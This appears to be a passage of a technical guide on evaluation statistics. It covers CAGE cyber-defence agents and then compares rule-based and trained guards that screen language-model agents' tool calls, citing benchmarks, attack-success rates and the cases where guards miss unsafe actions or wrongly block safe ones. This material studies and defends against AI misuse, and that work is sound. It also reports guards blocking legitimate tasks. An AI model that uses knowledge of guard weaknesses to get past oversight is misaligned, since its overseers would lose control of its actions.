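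### Pairing episodes

When two policies face the same environment seeds, the evaluator can subtract their scores episode by episode. For policies A and B over *n* seeds, the estimated difference and its standard error are

*d̄* = (1/*n*) Σ (*A*ᵢ − *B*ᵢ)

SE = *s*_d/√*n*

where *s*_d is the standard deviation of the individual differences. It depends on how closely the two sets of scores move together:

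*s*_d² = *s*_A² + *s*_B² − 2*ρs*_A*s*_B

If some seeds are hard for both policies, the correlation *ρ* between their scores is positive, and subtracting one score from the other on each seed removes the shared difficulty. If *ρ* is zero, pairing doesn't affect precision. If the seeds that suit one policy are bad for the other, *ρ* is negative and pairing makes the estimate less precise than separate seeds would.

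*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared simulated economies with and without a universal basic income, using the same seeds for both. For one training objective, the two versions' wealth inequality had a correlation of 0.963 across 22 seeds, and pairing made the estimated change in inequality much more precise. The paired 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, a clear reduction. Treating the 44 runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which leaves the direction of the change uncertain.

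KEEP benefits much less from pairing. Scenarios account for only 11% of its variance, so two copies of KEEP run on the same seeds have a correlation of about 0.11. Over 100 episodes, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference between them from about 8.9 points to 8.4. Sharma's pairs shared much more than a starting scenario because the seeds also controlled how both policies trained, whereas a rule and a trained policy can share only the environment's randomness.

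Comparing a policy with itself shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. For pairs of KEEP runs that differed only in sampling seed, the standard deviation of the per-episode differences ranged from 62.1 to 101.1 points. Over 100 episodes, the standard error of the mean difference is therefore 6.2 to 10.1 points, and the 95% interval is roughly ±12 to 20 points. The largest mean difference between two identical copies was 14.9 points. In another pair, one copy beat the other in 66 of 100 episodes, which would be significant in a simple test of wins and losses.

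First and second place in CAGE Challenge 4 are 4.65 points apart. If those entries are as noisy as KEEP, 100 episodes are too few to tell which is better. The margin of error would shrink to 4.65 points only after about 700 to 1,800 paired episodes, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 1,400 to 3,700. Both entries are heuristics without public code, so outsiders can't measure their actual noise or run the paired test.

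Fixing the seed makes scores look more precise than they are, because the interval then describes performance under that seed only. The organizers of the earlier CAGE Challenge 2 used one constant seed, and Wolk and colleagues report a 95% interval of only ±0.59 points for their best entry. They found a much wider spread with other seeds, which change how the attacker's exploits work and how well decoys stop them. However, they say that their models usually kept the same order under those seeds.

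### One checkpoint and its training method

More episodes give a better estimate of one checkpoint's score, but they can't show how well the next training run will turn out. If an evaluator trains *K* policies and tests each on *n* separate episodes, the variance of the overall average is approximately

*σ*²_train/*K* + *σ*²_episode/(*Kn*)

Increasing *n* shrinks only the second term.

Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from three seeds after fixing faults in its released training program, which had replayed the same network layout at every update. The three policies scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, each averaged over four sampling seeds. The released checkpoint scored −191.34 by the same measure. The best run roughly matched the released checkpoint, and the worst scored 126.75 points below the best.

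The three scores average −241.8 with a standard deviation of about 66, so the standard error across training runs is about 38 points. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the method's average is roughly −407 to −77. H-MARL Expert's lead of roughly 50 points over KEEP is good evidence that one released checkpoint outperforms the other, but it doesn't show that H-MARL's training method is better. Two of the three retrained policies were still improving when training stopped, so some of the spread may reflect how fast they learned.

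The same distinction affects the result on KEEP's busy check, which stops KEEP from choosing a new action while an earlier one is running. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP with and without the check from four paired seeds. The version without the check was ahead in all four pairs after 100 updates but behind in all four from 200 updates on, even when they restored the check for the test.

At 400 updates, the version trained with the check led by an average of 249.8 points. Within each pair, 100 test episodes were enough to show a clear difference between the two checkpoints. But each pair is only one independent test of the training method, regardless of the number of episodes, and across the four pairs the interval for the average lead runs from −0.4 to 500.0.

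Even the direction of an effect can depend on the training seed. When Rice and colleagues continued training the released KEEP against a more damaging attacker, one of three runs improved its score by 69.8 points and the other two lowered it by 52.1 and 124.2. A researcher with only one of those runs could have concluded either that extra training helps or that it hurts, depending on the seed.

### When no harm occurs in the test

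Suppose a driving planner completes all 1,118 scenarios of the Val14 benchmark without a collision. If its true collision rate is *p* per scenario and the scenarios are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − *p*)¹¹¹⁸. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence solves

(1 − *p*)¹¹¹⁸ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 0.27%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean episodes.

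A rate of 0.27% is one collision in about 370 scenarios. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds, so the collision-free record can't rule out a collision every hour and a half of such driving. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 scenarios without a collision.

Repeats of one scenario aren't independent evidence. KEEP's version of the evaluation script has a parallel mode that gives each worker a copy of one environment and then reuses it. With 12 workers, a run of 100 episodes contains at most 12 distinct episodes. A fixed rule would do the same thing in each repeat, so 100 episodes without a failure would count as only 12, and the upper limit on the rule's failure rate would be 22% rather than 3%.

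Total counts may not be enough to compare two policies on rare harms. Le Large and colleagues' shared safety check reduced PDM-Closed's at-fault collisions from 25 to 17. If all 17 were among the original 25, the check prevented eight collisions and caused none, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If none of the 17 were among the original 25, the check prevented 25 collisions and caused 17 new ones, which could easily be chance. Publishing the outcome of each scenario would show how many collisions the check prevented and how many it caused.

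### Changing the attacker

All these calculations assume that future episodes resemble the test. In CAGE Challenge 4, Rice and colleagues changed the scripted attacker in two ways. They made it break into machines faster and spend more of its time disrupting services, and they made it return more often to machines it already fully controlled. KEEP's score worsened steadily as they increased the second change:

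| Attacker | Weight on machines it already fully controls | KEEP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | −187.32 |
| Faster and more disruptive | None | −316.62 |
| Faster and more disruptive | 16% | −539.17 |
| Faster and more disruptive | 32% | −773.08 |
| Faster and more disruptive | 64% | −1,115.65 |

H-MARL Expert also scored −842.76 against the last attacker, a loss about six times as large as against the standard one. It stayed ahead of KEEP, so changing the attacker affected the size of the losses more than the ranking. Rice and colleagues' hand-written defenders scored better against this attacker, but they had help from a supervisor with privileged information, so their scores don't show that rules work better against it.

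A different attacker can be easier to defend against than the standard one. Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against eight scripted attackers from Trident, a framework for finding weaknesses in trained defenders. KEEP scored better against seven of them than against the standard attacker, with scores from −98.52 to −165.87. An evaluator who tested only those seven might conclude that KEEP is robust.

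### Changing the network

In an early test of unfamiliar conditions in 2022, Wolk and colleagues ran defenders they had trained for CAGE Challenge 2 on altered versions of the network, without retraining them. One version swapped the names and operating systems of two servers. Another gave the attacker extra routes from employees' machines to the servers.

| Defender | Original network | Two servers swapped | Extra attack routes |
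|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 37 trained networks | −57.1 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| One tuned network | −73.4 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| Restore-only rule | −823.9 | Within a few percent | Within a few percent |

The trained networks had a fixed set of inputs for each machine and had learned which decoys suited each server, so those decoys stopped working after the swap. The rule doesn't depend on which machine is which, so the swap had little effect on it.

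The voting defender's losses tripled after the change but were still about a fifth of the rule's. Percentage changes alone would make the rule look safer, because a policy that does badly under every condition can look stable. An evaluator should therefore report both policies' scores before and after the change.

The test with an unfamiliar attacker had a similar result. The new attacker sometimes wasted turns attacking machines it already held. This helped the rule, whose score improved from −192.6 to −175.2, but the voting defender's score worsened from −19.5 to −26.8. The voting defender had never trained against an attacker that tried to retake lost machines.

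Later experiments suggest that much of this brittleness came from how the networks represented machines. King and colleagues built two defenders for the same challenge, one with a fixed position for each machine and one that is graph-based, like KEEP. On the original network, the defenders scored −57.30 and −60.14 respectively. When the order of the machines was shuffled, the fixed-position defender fell to −1,950.72, almost as bad as acting at random, while the graph-based defender's score changed by less than 2%. However, the graph-based defender performed poorly when eight employee machines were added to the 13-machine network.

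Hand-written logic can also fail when conditions change slightly. The winner of CAGE Challenge 2 combined two trained experts, one for each of the challenge's active attackers, with a hand-written method for choosing between them. King and colleagues slowed the attackers by making them skip half their turns at random. The hand-written method then misclassified one slowed attacker as the other and chose the wrong expert. In the worst case, the winner's losses grew by 1,982%, even though the attacker was weaker.

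Other recent studies change different things, and not all of them test unfamiliar conditions:

- Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, trained attack agents on five versions of a network that differed only in their addresses, then tested them on a sixth. Even this change significantly worsened the performance of some methods designed to adapt. Agents built on pretrained language models succeeded most often, but they needed more computation and sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions.
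- *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) presents additions to existing trained defenders that let them work on networks of other sizes and layouts without retraining. The extended agents defended as well as standard PPO and used their actions more efficiently.
- *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) describes tests on networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 machines, but the training budget grows with the network. This measures whether the method scales to larger networks, not whether a finished policy can handle one it hasn't seen.

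The cyber-range test with missing machines was also milder than it sounds, because Nyberg and colleagues chose the machines to remove from a list of three, none of them on the direct attacker's planned route. The test is good evidence that the defenders keep working when a minor machine disappears, but not that they would work on another organization's network. The choice of attacker affected every defender's score more than the missing machines or the simulated employees did.

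Rules and trained policies both fail under specific changes, those that affect something the policy relies on, such as a machine's position in a list, an attacker's usual speed or a low rate of false alerts. Before the test, an evaluator can write down what each policy relies on and include at least one change to each item. A test with only one kind of change favors policies that don't depend on what it changes, such as a rule that ignores names when the test only renames machines, or a policy trained on false alerts when the test only adds those.

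The number of distinct conditions also limits what a study can conclude. In another simulator, King and colleagues tested their defenders on 50 new random networks, with ten episodes on each. For a claim about unfamiliar networks, their sample size is closer to 50 than to 500. Wolk and colleagues used three altered networks, so they have three examples, however many episodes they ran on each.

### What to disclose with a score

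Rice and colleagues examined five published sets of CAGE 4 results and found that none gave enough information to compare its scores with others. They propose five disclosures, which work for heuristics too with small additions:

1. **The exact policy.** For a trained policy, give the code version and a fingerprint of the checkpoint file, and say whether it is the released checkpoint or a retrained one. For a heuristic, publish the code with its tuned constants.
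2. **Sampling and spread.** State whether the policy samples its actions, which environment and policy seeds it used, and how many episodes it ran. Explain what any "±" refers to. Trident's ±1.42 for KEEP is the standard deviation across three runs of 500 episodes each, while the ±44.60 that H-MARL's developers report describes variation over 100 episodes.
3. **The scenario and scoring rule.** KEEP's Restores are correct 45.6% of the time if "correct" means that the attacker held the machine just before the Restore finished. The figure is 71.6% if it means that an alert had named the machine since its last cleaning. One published comparison lists 61% for KEEP and 71% for a new defender without giving its definition, so a reader can't tell which defender targets its Restores better.
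4. **The attacker.** Name it beside the score, because KEEP's −187.32 and −1,115.65 come from the same checkpoint. In other fields, the equivalent is the background traffic, weather or vehicle model.
5. **How actions were counted.** Report asserted and executed actions separately, and say which ones the score charges for. In CAGE 4, this means listing the Restores each policy requested and the number that ran.

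## Comparing rule-based and trained guards for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by requesting tool calls. To refund a customer, for example, it outputs the name of a refund tool, an order number and a payment method. A guard checks each request and returns "allow" or "block". A guard can be a set of written rules or a trained model.

### What a guard receives and returns

Some guards run before each tool call. They receive the proposed call and the record of the task so far, and their output determines whether the call runs. Others receive the full record of a finished task, with every request, tool call and result, and label it safe or unsafe. These labels are useful for audits and benchmarks but come too late to prevent harm.

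One kind of rule-based guard is an allow list, which names the permitted calls and blocks everything else. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies rules to tool names and arguments, so a rule can permit messages to only one recipient. Pattern rules search a command for dangerous text. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) combines 42 such patterns with 170 policy rules.

Written permission rules can also use the state of the system and earlier actions. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a check and a response. One example runs before any money transfer, checks whether the recipient is a relative and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, combine three kinds of rule:

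allow = (at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check failed with an error)

A refund might need a permit for the refund tool, plus requirements that the order belongs to the customer and that the customer has confirmed.

A trained guard is usually a language model fine-tuned on labeled examples. Llama Guard classifies text using built-in categories of harm, while DynaGuard takes a written policy as input along with the record.

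One wrapper can run either kind:

```
def check(guard, record, action, policy_text):
    answer = guard.judge(record, action, policy_text)
    if answer in ("safe", "PASS", "allow"):
        return ALLOW
    if answer in ("unsafe", "FAIL", "block"):
        return BLOCK
    return UNREADABLE
```

A fixed rule can't use the policy text at run time, so its author has to turn the same text into conditions before the test.

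### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. An agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are unsafe.

| Guard | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95.0% |
| Rule | 30 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 96.1% |
| Trained guard | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 90.0% |

The trained guard stops 90% of the unsafe actions but is less accurate than no guard, because accuracy gives a missed unsafe action and a wrongful block the same weight. If a miss counts as *c* wrongful blocks, the weighted error is 20*c* + 19 for the rule and 5*c* + 95 for the trained guard. These are equal at *c* = 76/15, so the trained guard is preferable only if a miss counts as more than about 5.1 wrongful blocks.

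Many guard benchmarks report F1 instead, which ignores correctly allowed actions:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + wrongful blocks + misses)

Here the rule scores 0.61 and the trained guard 0.47. On a benchmark where 74% of the actions are unsafe, the trained guard would score 0.93 and the rule 0.75 if each guard still caught the same percentage of unsafe actions and wrongly blocked the same percentage of safe ones. The ranking reverses only because the second test contains a higher proportion of unsafe actions.

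### RePolicy and its 19 comparators

In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard with 4 billion parameters to pick the relevant policies from a library, read them and then judge a record. They compared it with 19 other systems on 7,369 recorded tasks from six benchmarks, 73.7% of them unsafe. The table gives F1 for some of the systems, as a percentage averaged over the six benchmarks. The "always unsafe" row is calculated from the published class counts.

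| System | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RePolicy-4B | Trained guard | 88.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose model | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose model | 83.1 |
| "Always unsafe" | Fixed rule, calculated | 79.8 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Trained guard | 79.7 |
| DynaGuard-4B | Trained guard | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, RePolicy's starting point | General-purpose model | 58.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Trained guard | 42.2 |

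None of the 19 comparators was a fixed rule. The simplest fixed rule, which labels every record unsafe, would have beaten 16 of them. On the OpenAgentSafety benchmark it would score 79.1, while RePolicy scores 62.8 and no comparator exceeds 60.3. As a guard, this rule would stop the agent from doing anything, so the average F1 is a poor measure of how often a guard blocks legitimate work.

RePolicy does more than label every record unsafe. That fixed rule would get an F1 of 66.7 on ATBench, where half the records are safe. RePolicy gets 99.4, which means it makes at most about six mistakes per 1,000 records.

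All systems started from the same normalized records, but some received more information than others. Jiang and colleagues gave the candidate policies to guards that can use them, such as DynaGuard. The general-purpose models received only the record and a shared safety instruction, so RePolicy's four-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes any benefit from the policies. For guards with input limits, the researchers cut the middle out of longer records.

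A stronger rule-based baseline would be easy to add. The released library has 30 policies with 358 clauses, and an engineer could turn the checkable clauses into rules and run them on the same records.

### A rule as a training reward

Jiang and colleagues trained RePolicy with a rule-based reward that checked whether its output had the right format, picked the correct policy and gave the right label. These rules don't run when RePolicy evaluates a record, so it is still a trained guard.

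Rules can also provide the reward for training an agent. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents using rubrics, which are lists of mostly programmatic checks on tool choice, arguments, the final response and helpfulness. They compared the rubrics with a reward from a trained guard model and with a simpler rule that, for example, rewarded refusing a harmful request without calling any tool. For the agent built on Qwen3-8B, average risk across four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 24.2% with the simple rule, 26.0% with the guard model and 15.9% with RUBAS.

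On another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the simple rule and the guard model produced agents with lower risk (24.6% and 20.7%) than RUBAS did (28.2%). But both agents scored zero on a test of ordinary tool use because training had broken their output, so their low risk reflects an inability to use tools rather than safer choices.

An agent trained on a rule can still request an action that the rule forbids, but a guard that enforces the rule would block it. RUBAS therefore belongs with the learned policies in a comparison. Testing the same agent with and without a guard would show what the guard adds.

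### Direct comparisons of rules and trained guards

Direct evidence is thin. Few studies run deterministic rules and trained guards on the same live agents, and the two clearest ones disagree.

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) encoded the written policies of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench as AgentSpec rules and gave the same policies as text to DynaGuard-8B. Both guards rejected forbidden calls with an error message. The table shows results, in percent, for an agent built on Qwen3-32B. "Harm" is measured on 17 extra scenarios per domain in which a user asks for something forbidden.

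| Tasks | Guard | Followed policy | Completed task within policy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| Retail | AgentSpec rules | 84.1 | 37.4 | 2.0 |
| Retail | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 19.6 |
| Airline | None | 35.3 | 17.3 | 5.9 |
| Airline | AgentSpec rules | 79.3 | 38.7 | 0.0 |
| Airline | DynaGuard | 69.4 | 17.0 | 0.0 |

The rules did better on retail tasks, including with two smaller agents. DynaGuard probably blocked many necessary calls, since the agent completed fewer tasks with it than without a guard. Its higher harm score is weak evidence, because one scenario is worth about six points.

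The airline results are less clear. With the smallest agent, the rules allowed harm in 14.3% of scenarios and DynaGuard in 6.0%. The best airline completion score, 38.7%, is about the same as the do-nothing baseline's score on these tasks, so the completion scores are not evidence that either guard helped the agent serve customers.

Kamath and colleagues built a third guard, Agent-C, whose rules can check the contents of the shop's database. When Agent-C finds a violation, it makes the model generate a different call. It followed the policy in 100% of tasks, but the score checks the same policies that Agent-C enforces. Sankar and colleagues added a partly independent check to their own guard. The guard let through no call that its rules forbade, yet a judge model still flagged 6.5% of tasks for breaking the written policy, compared with 9.7% without a guard. The rules cover only the part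 of the policy that a tool-call check can enforce, and the judge also makes mistakes.

The second study's results favor trained guards. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached different guards to the same simulated household robot, controlled by GPT-4o. They tested the guards on 300 safe tasks and adversarial versions of 300 harmful ones.

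| Guard | Harm occurred | Safe tasks wrongly blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec rules | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard, checks the instruction | 20.1% | 2.7% | Below 63.8% |
| Llama Guard, checks the plan | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard (trained), checks the plan | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |

Llama Guard prevented far more harm than the rules when it checked the instruction, and it wrongly blocked about as few safe tasks. When it checked the robot's plan instead, it prevented slightly less harm and wrongly blocked eight times as many safe tasks. What a guard checks can therefore matter as much as whether it is rule-based or trained.

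The tasks may explain much of the disagreement. "Refund only to the original payment method" is a condition code can check exactly, whereas the ways to start a kitchen fire are hard to list. However, each study used only one set of AgentSpec rules, and other authors might have written better or worse ones.

Other comparisons are less direct. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, Progent lowered the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues report that it did better than three trained detectors, but those detectors look for malicious instructions, while Progent checks the agent's proposed tool calls. A language model also wrote and updated Progent's rules for each task, so only the checking was deterministic.

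Yang compared rules with a general-purpose language model, DeepSeek-V3. Yang also planned to test Llama Guard, but its server was unreachable. On 300 scenarios, the rules missed 5.4% of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe ones, while DeepSeek-V3 missed 2.3% and wrongly flagged 7.5%. When the same model ran inside NeMo Guardrails, a framework for chatbots, it flagged 96.2% of safe actions. Most of that increase came from changing the prompt and framework around the model, though Yang says it isn't a tuning artifact.

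Adding DeepSeek-V3 as a second check cut the rules' misses to 0.8% but raised wrongful flags to 9.0%. On the test, which had about as many unsafe actions as safe ones, this added 1.5 wrongful flags for each additional unsafe action caught. If only 5% of actions were unsafe, as in the hypothetical example, it would add about 28.

### Rules written after seeing the test

Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote their first household-robot rules from the benchmark's own risk descriptions. These rules eliminated every hazard in ten categories, while the robot's completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. When a language model wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 71% of the risks in unseen cases. The 71% is a better guide to how rules handle new situations, although the difference between the two results partly reflects who wrote the rules.

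Yang built a second test of 630 scenarios, added rules for cases the guard had missed, and then reported 96.7% accuracy on the same scenarios. Yang acknowledges that this figure doesn't measure performance on unseen cases. On the first test, four rules that matched made-up website names in the scenarios raised accuracy from 95.0% to 97.0%.

Choosing which version of a trained guard to report for each benchmark, based on its scores, fits the guard to the test just as patching a rule does. RePolicy scored 72.2 on OpenAgentSafety before reinforcement learning and 62.8 after, but Jiang and colleagues report the final version for every benchmark.

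### Unreadable answers and delay

A trained guard may give an answer other than "safe" or "unsafe". In the RePolicy evaluation, the wrapper for AgentDoG counted any answer that didn't begin with "unsafe" as safe, so a garbled answer about a dangerous record became a miss. DynaGuard could output only valid labels. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the researchers counted as unsafe.

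Rule-based guards can fail as well, for instance when an order has no recorded owner. LeanGuard then blocks the call, and AgentTrust sends it to a person for review. An evaluator should handle failures the same way for every guard and report how often each one failed. If 10 of the 1,000 answers in the invented example were unreadable, blocking those actions would stop nine or ten safe ones, while allowing them would let through an average of 0.5 unsafe ones.

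Rules are usually faster. AgentTrust's rules took a median of 1.7 milliseconds, while DeepSeek-V3 took 1.3 seconds, including the network connection. In the household tests, AgentSpec's checks took almost no time, and the trained guards took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task. But RoboSafe, whose rules depend on a language model's reasoning about every action, took 22.8 seconds. In *ToolSafe* (2026), AGrail, a guard agent that applies checklists, took about eight times as long per check as a trained guard model.

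Total running time is a poor measure of the delay a guard adds. The household robot ran 4% faster with one version of EMBGuard than with no guard, because tasks ended early when the guard blocked them. A block can also lengthen a task if the agent keeps trying. The evaluator should time the guard's computation separately.

### What recorded tests cannot show

RePolicy's evaluation uses recordings of agents, so every guard judges the same actions and an evaluator can compare their decisions on each one. But a recorded agent can't react to a block. A live agent might ask the customer for a missing confirmation, repeat the call or give up, so a wrongful block could delay the task by a few seconds or make it fail.

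Sankar and colleagues tested the effect of LeanGuard's feedback on five Qwen models using τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Without a guard, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. When LeanGuard's message stated only that a call had not run, they completed 68.9%. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9% and later corrected 48 blocked actions, up from 34. Four of the five models did better with the explanation, but the largest did worse, falling from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so some of these differences may be noise.

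A live test also shows when permissions are too narrow. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

In a live comparison, the agent should receive the same message after every block, whichever guard is running. If the rule-based guard's message includes the broken condition and the trained guard's message is only "unsafe", the agent may recover more often with the rule-based guard because of the message. An evaluator can first run both guards with a bare refusal, then run them again with their own explanations.

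In live runs, the guards no longer judge exactly the same actions. In the τ²-bench experiment, the agents sampled their outputs and another model played the customer, so two runs of one task could diverge before a guard blocked anything. Running the guards on recorded runs first shows which actions they judge differently, and repeated live runs then show how those differences affect the task.
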